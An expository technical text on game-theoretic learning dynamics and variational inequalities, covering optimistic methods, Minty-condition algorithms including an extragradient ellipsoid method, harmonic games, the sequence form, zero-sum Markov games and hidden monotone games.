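| Best | 1/√K | K^(−1/6) |

The 1/log K bound comes from the same game. The bad stretch begins after at most about (1/δ)·log(1/δ) rounds and lasts about 1/δ rounds, so by the time it ends, it makes up at least a fraction of order 1/log(1/δ) of all rounds played.

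The bound for the best round combines two estimates, where δ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Early on, the players pass through a profile with a gap of order δ. The average gap over the whole run is at most of order K^(−1/4)·δ^(−1/2). The smaller of these estimates is largest when δ = K^(−1/6), so the best round has a gap of at most order K^(−1/6). This rate is still very slow, since K^(−1/6) falls to 0.01 only after 10¹² rounds. The bound is also more useful for computing an equilibrium than for playing one, because a program that knows the payoffs can check the gap of each profile and keep the best, but players cannot replay their best round.

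### Convergence without a common rate

Orabona (2026) proves in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium when both players choose probability vectors. The proof holds for every convex-concave f with Lipschitz gradients and any constant step size below 1/(3L), provided the players start with positive probability on every pure strategy. An earlier proof by Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas covered only zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium.

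Popov proved the corresponding result for optimistic gradient in 1980, for the same range of step sizes. He showed that the players' moves become ever shorter, so any profile they keep returning to must be an equilibrium. Short moves don't guarantee this with multiplicative weights, because a pure strategy's probability changes little in absolute terms when it is near zero, even if that strategy is the best one available. The players might therefore slow down near a boundary point that is not an equilibrium.

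ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, proved the lemma that rules this out. Suppose the players kept returning close to a profile that gives probability zero to a strategy that would do better there. Near this profile, each round multiplies that strategy's probability by at least some fixed factor above 1. After a sufficiently late visit, the players would also stay near the profile forever. The probability would then have to grow geometrically while staying close to zero, which is impossible.

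Orabona's theorem is consistent with the slow game of 2024 because it guarantees only that the players eventually reach the equilibrium for each fixed δ. For any number of rounds, there is still a δ small enough that they are far from the equilibrium after that many rounds. Similarly, each function that equals 1 up to 1/δ and 0 afterwards tends to 0, but at any given time some of these functions still equal 1.

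Any bound on the speed must therefore depend on the game. For zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved geometric convergence in 2021, with a time scale of at least exp(1/δ), where δ is again the smallest equilibrium probability. For the two-by-two game with δ = 0.01, that bound becomes informative only after more than 10⁴³ rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove geometric convergence without assuming uniqueness, for a class that includes every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. Their constants also depend on the game.

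## Algorithms that need only the Minty condition

Extragradient can solve a VI even if F is not monotone, as long as the Minty condition holds, meaning that the Minty VI has a solution. The number of steps then grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that reduces this to a polynomial in the dimension and in log(1/ε), which is proportional to the number of correct digits. Neither method requires checking the condition first, and there is probably no efficient way to check it in general.

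### What the condition allows

If F is monotone, every solution x* of the VI satisfies the Minty inequality, F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X. The same is true if F is pseudomonotone, meaning that for every pair of points, F(x')·(x − x') ≥ 0 implies F(x)·(x − x') ≥ 0. The Minty condition requires only that at least one solution satisfy the Minty inequality, and other solutions may not.

Three losses for a single player on [−1, 1] show the difference.

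- The gradient of x² is monotone.
- The gradient of x³ + x is pseudomonotone because it is positive everywhere, but it is not monotone because it falls from 4 to 1 between −1 and 0.
- The gradient of x³ is not even pseudomonotone. The VI has the solutions −1 and 0, and only −1 is a Minty solution, since gradient steps from negative x lead away from 0.

With a single player, a Minty solution x* is always a global minimiser, because the Minty inequality implies that the loss never falls along a straight line leading away from x*.

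Games with convex losses can also satisfy the condition without being monotone. Suppose three players each show a coin. If the number of tails is even, players 1 and 2 each pay one unit to player 3, and if it is odd, player 3 pays one unit to each of them. Let rᵢ be player i's probability of heads minus the probability of tails. The expected losses are r₁r₂r₃, r₁r₂r₃ and −2r₁r₂r₃, so in these coordinates

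F(r) = (r₂r₃, r₁r₃, −2r₁r₂).

The profile r = 0, in which everyone tosses a fair coin, is a Minty solution because F(r)·r = 0 for every r, and it is the only one. The equilibria are the profiles in which at least two players toss fair coins, and they form three segments that cross at the centre. This set is not convex, so F is not monotone, and no positive weights on the players' losses can make it monotone.

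Average play converges to a solution in monotone games, but it may not when only the Minty condition holds. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example F(x, y) = (2 + y)·(−y, x) on the square [−1, 1]², whose only Minty solution is (0, 0). Players who start at distance 1 from (0, 0) and follow their gradients in continuous time move around a circle, three times as fast at the top as at the bottom. They therefore spend more time in the lower half, and their average tends to about (0, −0.27), which does not solve the VI. Earlier algorithms that solve monotone VIs with log(1/ε) dependence rely on such averages.

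### Where the extragradient proof uses the condition

For η < 1/L, the expansion behind the 1/K rate for extragradient gives, for every u in X,

‖zₖ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − u‖² − 2ηF(wₖ)·(wₖ − u) − (1 − η²L²)‖zₖ − wₖ‖².

This uses only the Lipschitz condition and the properties of projections. Let u be a Minty solution x*. The Minty inequality at the trial point wₖ makes the middle term at most 0, so zₖ gets closer to x* at every step unless zₖ = wₖ, in which case zₖ solves the VI. The proof compares wₖ only with x*, whereas monotonicity is a condition on every pair of points.

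Let d be the distance from the starting profile to x*. Adding up K steps shows that in at least one of them

‖zₖ − wₖ‖² ≤ d²/((1 − η²L²)K).

Without constraints and with η = 1/(√2·L), the best of the first K profiles therefore satisfies ‖F‖² ≤ 4L²d²/K, the same bound as for the last iterate in monotone games. Reaching ‖F‖ ≤ ε takes at most 4L²d²/ε² steps. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) credits this rate to a 2015 paper by Dang and Lan.

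The proof for the last iterate also requires that the length of F never increase. That step compares two arbitrary points, so it fails under the Minty condition. The players should therefore keep the best profile they have found.

### The extragradient ellipsoid algorithm

With extragradient, each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 100. With the ellipsoid method, a standard tool of convex optimisation, each digit adds a fixed number of steps. The method maintains an ellipsoid that contains the target set and tests the ellipsoid's centre at each step. If the centre fails, the method needs a cut, which is a plane through the centre with the whole target set on one side. It then replaces the ellipsoid with a smaller one that contains the half on that side. If a profile has N coordinates, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(5N)) per step.

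The method needs a convex target set and an efficient test for whether a point is a solution. Anagnostides and colleagues search for Minty solutions, which form a convex set but are hard to test for, so they test each centre a only for being a VI solution. This test just minimises the linear function F(a)·x over X, though the VI solutions themselves may not form a convex set. If a fails the test, the Minty inequality at a gives F(a)·(x* − a) ≤ 0 for every Minty solution x*, which is a valid cut. If a lies outside X, any plane that separates it from X gives a valid cut.

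This plain version can still fail if the Minty set is a single point, because the ellipsoid can become ever thinner without any of its centres solving the VI. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed such a run on the square [−1, 1]². The centres alternated between the lines x = ⅛ and x = −⅛, and F pointed up at one and down at the other. After 1,293 steps, the ellipse was less than 10⁻²¹⁸ wide, and every centre had violated the VI by at least 0.519. The values of F were consistent with a Lipschitz constant of 8 and with the existence of a Minty solution. The run stopped when 2,048-bit arithmetic was no longer precise enough, so it does not prove that all later centres would also fail.

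Ellipsoid methods usually handle flat sets by continuing in a lower-dimensional space once the ellipsoid is thin enough. This does not work here because F(a) may be perpendicular to that space. In that case F(a) provides no cut within the space, even though the centre a is not a solution.

The solution is to take a gradient step from the centre before making the cut. Let

ã = Π(a − ηF(a)), with η = 1/(2L),

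and use F(ã) instead of F(a) as the direction of the cut, which still passes through a. For every Minty solution x*,

F(ã)·(a − x*) = F(ã)·(ã − x*) + F(ã)·(a − ã) ≥ F(ã)·(a − ã),

because the Minty inequality holds at ã. The projection inequality gives F(a)·(a − ã) ≥ 2L‖a − ã‖², and replacing F(a) with F(ã) changes the left side by at most L‖a − ã‖². Therefore

F(ã)·(a − x*) ≥ L‖a − ã‖².

Suppose that X contains the ball of radius 1 around the origin and lies within the ball of radius R, and that F never has length above B. If a violates the VI by more than ε, the gradient step has a length of at least ε/(B + 4RL). The right side is then at least

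γ = ε²L/(B + 4RL)².

Every Minty solution therefore lies at least γ/B away from the cutting plane, whereas the plain cut may pass right through it.

This margin prevents the ellipsoid from becoming too thin. No cut removes any point of X within γ/B of a Minty solution x*. If we shrink X towards x* by a factor of γ/(2RB), the small copy stays within that distance and contains a ball of radius γ/(2RB). Every ellipsoid must contain this ball, but the volume keeps falling, so the search has to end with a VI solution. With slightly different constants, Anagnostides and colleagues obtain a limit of about

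5N² ln(32R²BN/γ)

steps. Each further digit of accuracy adds about 23N² steps.

For example, let X be the unit ball in N = 10 dimensions, with L = B = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The ellipsoid bound is about 18,000 steps, and the bound for extragradient started at the centre is about 3 × 10¹³. The extragradient bound does not depend on N, so the comparison reverses when N is large. For a neural network with a million weights, the ellipsoid bound exceeds 10¹⁴ steps, and each step updates a matrix with N² entries.

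The algorithm does not generally find a Minty solution, and no efficient algorithm can. Anagnostides and colleagues show this with a function on the cube [−1, 1]ᴺ that is flat except for a dent at one unknown corner, which is the Minty solution. The gradient is zero outside the dent and so doesn't help locate it, and finding the corner takes on the order of 2ᴺ queries. The flat points all solve the VI, and the algorithm may return any of them.

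In a game with convex losses and independent constraints this limitation does no harm, because every VI solution is an equilibrium. In minimisation it matters, and a stronger assumption removes it. A function f is quasar-convex if, for some minimiser x* and some λ between 0 and 1,

f(x*) ≥ f(x) + (1/λ)∇f(x)·(x* − x) for every x.

Convex functions satisfy this with λ = 1. The assumption implies the Minty condition. It also implies that any point violating the VI by at most ε has a value within ε/λ of the minimum. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore obtain the first algorithm that minimises quasar-convex functions in time polynomial in N and log(1/ε).

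### Checking the condition

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that deciding whether the Minty condition holds is coNP-complete, even for two-player games in which each loss is linear in each player's strategy. When the condition fails, a short proof of this always exists, but an efficient algorithm that decides every case would imply P = NP.

In their hard games, player 2's loss is constant. If player 1's loss f₁ is linear in x₁, then

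F(x)·(x − x*) = f₁(x₁, x₂) − f₁(x*₁, x₂),

so a Minty solution is a strategy for player 1 that is best against everything player 2 can do. Deciding whether such a dominant strategy exists includes the NP-hard problem of maximising a function over a cube when the function is linear in each of two groups of variables. The problem becomes easy if the input lists every payoff of a finite game, since a linear program can then decide it. But such a list has exponentially many entries in the number of players.

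The ellipsoid algorithm can be run without knowing whether the Minty condition holds. If it runs out of steps, it can output a proof that the condition fails. This proof is a probability distribution over profiles x such that, for every fixed x' in X, the average of F(x)·(x' − x) is at least some positive constant. Such a distribution rules out a Minty solution x*, because the average would be at most 0 for x' = x*.

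The coordination game has a simple certificate of this kind, in which both players choose heads together half the time and tails together the other half. A player who instead commits to any fixed strategy matches the other player only half the time, so the average of F(x)·(x' − x) is 2 for every x'.

The algorithm constructs a certificate from the points ã in its run. Once the ellipsoid is too small, every x' in X violates the Minty inequality by at least γ/2 at one of these points. By the minimax theorem, there is a single mixture of the points over which every x' violates the inequality by at least γ/2 on average. Finding this mixture is a convex problem of moderate size.

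Finding an approximate VI solution is PPAD-complete, and deciding whether a certificate exists is NP-complete. But an algorithm can find one or the other in polynomial time. This does not make equilibria easy to compute in general, because in a hard game the algorithm may return a certificate instead of a solution.

### Harmonic games

Harmonic games are finite games of conflict in which the players' incentives to deviate always balance. Candogan and colleagues introduced them in 2011 and showed that every finite game splits into a harmonic part and a part with aligned interests. In the general definition, a game is harmonic if every pure strategy j of every player i has a weight μᵢ(j) > 0 such that, for every pure profile a,

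Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢ(j)(fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)) = 0.

Each term is how much player i's loss would fall if they switched from aᵢ to j. In the three-coin game, all the weights can be 1. Turning over a coin changes the losses of players 1 and 2 by 2 each and the loss of player 3 by 4 in the opposite direction, so the sum is zero. Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are also harmonic.

Let mᵢ be the sum of player i's weights, and let x*ᵢ be the mixed strategy that plays each j with probability μᵢ(j)/mᵢ. The definition is then equivalent to

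Σᵢ mᵢFᵢ(x)·(xᵢ − x*ᵢ) = 0 for every x,

where Fᵢ is player i's part of F. This is a weighted Minty VI that holds with equality, and x* is a Nash equilibrium.

If all the weights are equal, x* is uniform play, and there is nothing to compute. Otherwise the weights are unknown and may be extremely unequal, so Anagnostides and colleagues search for the mᵢ together with the strategies. This enlarged problem satisfies the ordinary Minty condition, but its Lipschitz constant L can be exponentially large because recovering the strategies requires dividing by the mᵢ. The ellipsoid algorithm remains efficient because its running time depends on log L, whereas the extragradient bound grows with L². This gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria in harmonic games with many players, provided one can compute expected losses efficiently without listing every payoff.

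Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that optimistic learning converges to an equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games with any number of players. The result covers optimistic multiplicative weights and the corresponding extragradient method. With a small enough constant step size η, a Bregman divergence from the limit after k steps is at most proportional to exp(−cη²k), where c > 0 depends on the game and the starting point.

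The proof follows the same pattern as the comparison of gradient and proximal steps on f = xy. In continuous time, the weighted equality keeps a suitable divergence from x* constant. Ordinary discrete steps increase this divergence, implicit steps reduce it, and optimistic steps are close enough to implicit ones to reduce it too. If several profiles x* satisfy the equality, the players converge to the one closest to their starting point, as measured by a weighted divergence.

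One family of examples in the paper includes the three-player game with losses

r₁(2r₂ − 3r₃), r₂(3r₃ − r₁) and r₃(r₁ − 2r₂),

where the rᵢ have the same meaning as in the three-coin game. Its equilibria form the segment (t, t/2, t/3) with t between −1 and 1. In simulations of a game from this family, optimistic play converged to different equilibria from different starting points, while multiplicative weights without optimism moved away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

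The operator of this game is not monotone, but it becomes monotone if we multiply the three losses by 1, 2 and 3. Such weights exist for every harmonic game in which each loss is a sum of interactions between pairs of players. The theorem therefore goes furthest beyond monotone games when three or more players interact at once. In that case it needs the extra assumption that the Jacobian, in suitable coordinates, is invertible at every equilibrium the players could reach.

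The three-coin game violates this assumption. At a small distance r from the centre, F is of order r², so each step can shorten r by at most order r². Therefore, no method of this type can approach the centre at a geometric rate.

### The weak Minty condition

Some problems have no Minty solution but come close to having one. Consider a zero-sum game on the whole plane with

f(x, y) = −½ax² + bxy + ½ay²,

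where a and b are positive. The function is concave in the minimiser's variable and convex in the maximiser's, the reverse of what the theory of monotone games requires. The origin is the only VI solution. It is not a Minty solution, because F(z)·z = −a‖z‖².

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, allow the inequality to fail by an amount that depends on the length of F. The weak Minty condition requires a point z* such that

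F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for every z.

Some papers use ρ/2 where others use ρ, so their limits on ρ look twice as large. The example satisfies the condition with ρ = a/L², where L = √(a² + b²). The product ρL = a/L is small when the interaction between the players is much stronger than each player's own curvature.

Their method, EG+, is extragradient with an update shorter than the trial step. Let the trial step have size 1/L and the update have size s:

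wₖ = zₖ − (1/L)F(zₖ),

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − sF(wₖ).

The Lipschitz condition gives ‖F(wₖ) − F(zₖ)‖ ≤ ‖F(zₖ)‖, which implies 2F(wₖ)·F(zₖ) ≥ ‖F(wₖ)‖². Together with the weak Minty inequality at wₖ, this gives

F(wₖ)·(zₖ − z*) ≥ (1/(2L) − ρ)‖F(wₖ)‖².

Expanding the square of the update then yields

‖zₖ₊₁ − z*‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − z*‖² − s(1/L − 2ρ − s)‖F(wₖ)‖².

The trial step gains enough to offset the violation if ρ < 1/(2L) and s is smaller than 1/L − 2ρ. If s is half that limit, the smallest ‖F(wₖ)‖² in K steps is at most 4L²d²/((1 − 2ρL)²K), so the number of steps needed still grows as 1/ε². The original analysis fixed s at 1/(2L) and proved convergence only for ρ < 1/(8L).

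Later papers raised the limit on ρ to 1/(2L) in 2022 and, for unconstrained problems only, to about 0.63/L in early 2024. *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* (Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright, 2024) describes these results and extends the range to every ρ < 1/L, even with constraints, with the same dependence on ε up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the limit on a/L rises from one eighth to one, so any b > 0 is enough.

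Alacaoglu and colleagues use approximate proximal point steps of size η. These steps are well defined if η > ρ, and the problem to solve at each step is strongly monotone if η < 1/L. Some η satisfies both conditions whenever ρ < 1/L. Earlier proofs needed ρ ≤ η/2 because they required that a full proximal step never move two points further apart. Alacaoglu and colleagues move only a fraction 1 − ρ/η of the way to the proximal point, so η > ρ is enough.

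Another paper had conjectured that methods using only gradients cannot handle ρ above 1/L. At ρ = 1/L, the condition already covers a single player minimising −½Lx², whose gradient steps move away from the only stationary point.

A stronger form of the condition gives a faster rate. An operator is cohypomonotone if, for every pair of points,

(F(z) − F(z'))·(z − z') ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(z')‖².

This reduces to the weak Minty condition when F(z') = 0. Alacaoglu and colleagues combine their partial proximal steps with a pull towards the starting point, as in anchored methods. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε gradients, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order even for monotone operators.

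Noise is harder to handle here than in monotone games. The usual remedy is to shrink all the step sizes over time, but the trial step has to stay long enough to compensate for the violation. In *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023) keep the trial step fixed and shrink only the update. They prove convergence with probability one, using one additional gradient evaluation per step instead of averaging more and more samples. *Beyond first-order methods for non-convex non-concave min-max optimization* (2023) extends the approach to higher derivatives under a variant of the condition.

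The ellipsoid algorithm also works when the Minty condition is slightly violated. Anagnostides and colleagues replace ‖F(x)‖² with the square of the amount by which x violates the VI, a quantity that is also meaningful with constraints. If ρ ≤ 1/(72R²L), the running time remains polynomial in N and log(1/ε).

The convergence proofs guarantee only a first-order stationary point, which may be a poor outcome for the players. At the origin of the example, each player's strategy is the worst possible reply to the other's. The same is true at the centre of the square in the game f(x, y) = y² − x².

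The weak Minty condition holds in some problems that are studied for other reasons. One is von Neumann's ratio game, in which the players choose mixed strategies x and y and the payoff is (x·Ry)/(x·Sy), with matrices R and S. It is a simple case of a game played over many rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe an instance that has no Minty solution but satisfies the weak condition. They also cite an experiment on a random instance without a Minty solution, where extragradient still converged, but more slowly. Alacaoglu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the weak Minty condition or cohypomonotonicity holds when training generative adversarial networks or classifiers that resist manipulated inputs, the applications that motivated much of this work.

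## Games that become convex after a change of variables

Whether a loss is convex depends on how the player writes down a strategy. A player who chooses a probability p to minimise (p − ½)² has a convex loss. If the player instead chooses a number θ and plays p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the loss levels off for large θ and is no longer convex. Relabelling each player's strategies one for one preserves the equilibria of a game but can create or destroy monotonicity, so some games with nonconvex losses are monotone in other variables.

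### A two-round bluffing game

Two players each put one unit into a pot. Player 1 sees a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and player 2 does not. In each of two rounds, player 1 either bets another unit or gives up the pot, and player 2 either matches the bet or gives up the pot. If player 2 matches both bets, player 1 wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low card. To keep the game small, suppose player 1 always bets with a high card. With a low card, player 1 bets with probability a in the first round and b in the second. Player 2 matches with probability c in the first round and d in the second.

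Player 2's expected loss, which is also player 1's expected gain, is

G = ½(2a + c + cd − 3ac + 4abc − 5abcd).

The products ab and cd make the game nonconvex. Suppose player 2 always matches the first bet and never the second, so that G = ½(1 − a + 4ab). Player 1 gains ½ by never bluffing (a = b = 0) and gains 2 by bluffing in both rounds (a = b = 1). At the midpoint, a = b = ½, the gain is ¾, which is less than the average of those two gains, 1¼. So player 1's payoff is not concave in (a, b).

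Player 1 could get exactly 1¼ by tossing a coin to choose between the two plans. Player 1 would then always follow a first bluff with a second, so the coin toss corresponds to a = ½ and b = 1. Averaging the probabilities move by move loses this connection between the rounds.

To keep it, use the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Let u = a and v = ab be the probabilities that player 1 is willing to bluff at least once and twice, and let s = c and t = cd be the corresponding probabilities for player 2's matching. Then

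G = ½(2u + s + t − 3us + 4vs − 5vt),

with 0 ≤ v ≤ u ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ t ≤ s ≤ 1. This is linear in each player's own variables, and both strategy sets are triangles, so the game is convex-concave. Setting the four partial derivatives to zero gives the equilibrium. Player 1 bluffs with probability 3/5 in the first round and 1/3 in the second, while player 2 matches with probabilities 2/3 and 4/5. Player 1 wins 0.6 units per hand on average.

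In the original variables, the VI also has solutions that are not equilibria. One is a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, where player 1 always bets and player 2 gives up at once, losing 1 on average. Player 2 could reduce this loss to 0 by matching both bets. But matching only the first bet increases the loss, and changing d has no effect while c = 0, so no allowed change in c and d reduces the loss to first order. In the new variables, player 2 can reduce the loss to first order by increasing s and t together.

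### The sequence form

The same construction works for any finite game tree in which the players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget their own earlier moves or observations. Each sequence of a player's moves gets a weight, which is the product of that player's probabilities along it. At each decision point, the weights of the continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. The probability of reaching an end of the game is the product of one weight from each player and the probability of the chance events along the way. Expected payoffs in two-player games are therefore bilinear in the weights, and F is monotone if the game is also zero-sum.

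This is the sequence form, which I. V. Romanovskii published in 1962 and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed independently in the 1990s. The number of sequences grows at most linearly with the size of the game tree, whereas the number of complete plans can grow exponentially. Without perfect recall, a single decision point may follow several sequences, and the constraints on their weights are no longer linear. Koller and Megiddo proved that solving such zero-sum games is NP-hard.

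With perfect recall, linear programming solves the game. In the example, player 2 minimises w subject to 0 ≤ t ≤ s ≤ 1 and

w ≥ ½(s + t), w ≥ ½(2 − 2s + t), w ≥ ½(2 + 2s − 4t).

The right-hand sides are player 2's expected losses against an opponent who never bluffs, bluffs once or bluffs twice. In larger games, the opponent may have exponentially many plans, but linear programming duality replaces the constraint for each plan with one for each sequence.

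### Zero-sum Markov games

A Markov game moves between a finite number of states. In each state, both players simultaneously choose actions, which determine a payment and the probabilities of the next state. Either later payments are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step, or the game stops with some probability after each step. A policy gives a player's action probabilities in every state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 and proved that the zero-sum version has a minimax value and an equilibrium.

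The sequence form is little help here because play can continue indefinitely. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that converting such a game to a tree makes it exponentially larger as the number of steps grows. Even with a single state, where the game is von Neumann's ratio game, the value can behave badly as a function of the policies. One of their instances has these payments from the minimiser, who picks the row, to the maximiser:

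| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The game stops with probability ½ after row 1 and always stops after row 2. If p is the probability of row 1 and q that of column 1, the expected total payment is

V(p, q) = (0.1(p − q) − pq)/(1 − p/2).

The denominator appears because p affects both the payment in each round and the number of rounds. V is not convex in p. When q = 1, V is −0.1 at p = 0 and −2 at p = 1, but −0.73 at p = ½, above their average of −1.05. The only equilibrium is p = q = 0, and it violates the Minty inequality at p = q = 1, where F(z)·(z − z*) = −1.6. No other profile is a Minty solution either.

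Shapley's method avoids this difficulty by treating the future as fixed. Let w(s) be an estimate of the game's value from state s. If the players choose actions a and b in state s and the rest of the game is worth w, the expected total is

M(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′),

where r is the immediate payment, P is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum is over all next states. For a fixed w, this is an ordinary matrix game, bilinear in the players' probabilities at s, and its value becomes the new estimate w(s). Changing the entries of a matrix by at most δ changes its value by at most δ, so each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the one-state game, the continuation probability of ½ plays the role of γ. A first guess of −1 becomes −0.4, then −0.1, and then the true value, 0.

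Setting w to the value of the current policies and then solving the matrix games to get new policies can cycle. Li (2026), in *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prevents this by adding a strongly convex penalty to each player's loss in the matrix games and shrinking it geometrically. With the penalty, each update is a step of Newton's method on the equations that define the value. The error after a step is at most proportional to the square of the previous error, divided by the penalty weight. The penalty shrinks slowly enough for the error to keep falling, and the duality gap reaches ε after on the order of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)² steps. The bound is no better than the one for Shapley's method, but the updates work directly with policies and treat both players alike.

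### Learning the policies by gradient steps

These methods require the payments and transition probabilities. Players who don't know them can still estimate the gradient of V from their own actions and payments, and take gradient steps on their policies. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that V satisfies a condition called gradient dominance. For a fixed policy y of the maximiser, up to a small error from forced exploration,

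V(x, y) − min over x′ of V(x′, y) ≤ C · max over x̄ of ∇ₓV(x, y)·(x − x̄),

and a similar inequality holds for the maximiser. If no feasible move improves a player's loss to first order, the player is already playing a best reply, so first-order stationary points are equilibria.

The constant C depends on how often play starts in the states that a best reply would visit. In the bluffing game, once player 2 always gives up in the first round, play never reaches the second round, and the gradient gives no information about d. If some hands started in the second round, the gradient would show whether matching there was worthwhile.

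Even with gradient dominance, the players can cycle, as they can in matrix games. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore make one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player stays close to a best reply, so the slow player in effect minimises the maximum of V(x, y) over y. For a target error ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller, ignoring constants. The number of games needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game, the inverse of the stopping probability, and a coefficient that measures how poorly the starting states cover the states that best replies visit. The players must agree beforehand on who is slow, and the guarantee covers only the slow player's policy, averaged over the run. To get a guarantee for the other player, the two can swap roles and run the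 method again.

With extragradient, the players need no such agreement because both use the same step size. It converged in the ratio-game experiment mentioned earlier, but Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether it always converges.

Learning rules that combine gradient steps with Shapley's recursion have stronger guarantees. In Zhang (2026), *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, each player sees the state, their own action and their own payment, and both use the same rule. They learn a regularised matrix game at each state while slowly updating their value estimates. If w now estimates the value multiplied by 1 − γ, and payments lie between 0 and 1, the duality gap of the policies is at most

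(2/(1 − γ)²) · (largest gap in any of the matrix games + largest error of w in Shapley's equations),

so it is enough to make both errors small. With high probability, the gap of the current policies falls as t^(−1/4) after t rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate for the policies in every round was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds instead of more than 500. The theorem assumes that, whatever policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below a fixed bound. This excludes games in which one player can permanently block access to part of the game.

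Some players care about more than a sum of rewards, such as how evenly they explore. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies losses that are convex in a player's discounted frequencies of state-action pairs. Shapley's recursion does not work for these games. Switching from policies to frequencies makes the losses convex, but the frequencies one player can achieve depend on the other player's policy, so the players' constraints are no longer independent.

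Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore keep the policies as variables and use the frequencies only in the proof and in a penalty. If every state has a positive probability of being the first, their two policy gradient methods need on the order of ε^(−5.5) and ε^(−6) iterations to find an equilibrium up to error ε. They tested the methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth, useless action, where each player remembers the previous round. Over 100 random starts, the average amount a player could gain by exploiting the policies fell to a small positive level set by the penalty. A larger penalty sped up convergence but made the final policies more exploitable.

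### Hidden monotone games

A neural network that plays a game has weights θ, but only the strategy it outputs affects its opponents. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, call a game hidden monotone if each player i chooses θᵢ, a smooth map χᵢ turns it into a strategy xᵢ = χᵢ(θᵢ), and the game is monotone in the strategies x. They require that the maps can come arbitrarily close to every strategy and that their Jacobians have full rank everywhere, so that a player can move the strategy in any direction by adjusting θᵢ. If the game in x is zero-sum and convex-concave, the game in θ is hidden convex-concave.

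Let F be the operator of the game in x and J the Jacobian of the combined map. By the chain rule, the gradients in θ are JᵀF(x). If the players follow them in continuous time, the strategies move as

x′(t) = −JJᵀF(x).

The matrix JJᵀ can turn this movement away from the equilibrium, even if F is strongly monotone. The preconditioned method of Sakos and colleagues multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of JᵀJ, which cancels the effect of JJᵀ and gives x′(t) = −F(x). The distance to the equilibrium in strategy space then changes as it would if the players chose x directly.

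For discrete steps, Sakos and colleagues also assume that the singular values of J stay between two positive constants. If F is strongly monotone, the squared distance falls geometrically with exact gradients and at a rate of 1/t with noisy ones. If F is only monotone, the average strategy converges at a rate of 1/√t, up to a logarithmic factor, but finding weights that produce this average may be intractable.

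The experiments used small fixed networks to turn each player's parameters into a probability. In a regularised matching pennies game, the preconditioned method converged geometrically, while plain gradient steps converged more slowly and erratically. The second game had 30 players, each with five parameters, deciding whether to visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. Over 100 random starts, the preconditioned method again converged geometrically, but plain gradient steps did not reach the equilibrium.

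D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, avoid the matrix inversion. They compute the strategy that a gradient step in x would produce, and then train the networks to output it by minimising

ℓₖ(θ) = ½‖χ(θ) − (xₖ − ηF(xₖ))‖².

This is an ordinary regression problem, so any standard optimiser can work on it. One Gauss-Newton step on this problem is exactly the preconditioned step.

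The networks need not solve each regression exactly. Suppose each round reduces the excess of ℓₖ over its minimum to at most α² times its initial value, where α ≤ μ/(2L), and η = 2μ/(5L²). If the reachable strategies form a convex set with an equilibrium in its relative interior, then each round multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − μ²/(5L²). This guaranteed rate is about five times slower than the one for exact gradient steps. The theorem does not give the number of optimiser steps per round, since regression with a neural network can be hard.

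Any α < 1 is enough for convergence in minimisation, but not in games. For f(x, y) = ½x² + xy − ½y², D'Orazio and colleagues consider players who take the gradient steps for xy instead. Each step halves the regression loss, so α = 1/√2, but the players spiral outwards for every η. The theorem guarantees convergence for small enough η when α < μ/L. Here μ = 1 and L = √2, so α is exactly equal to that bound.

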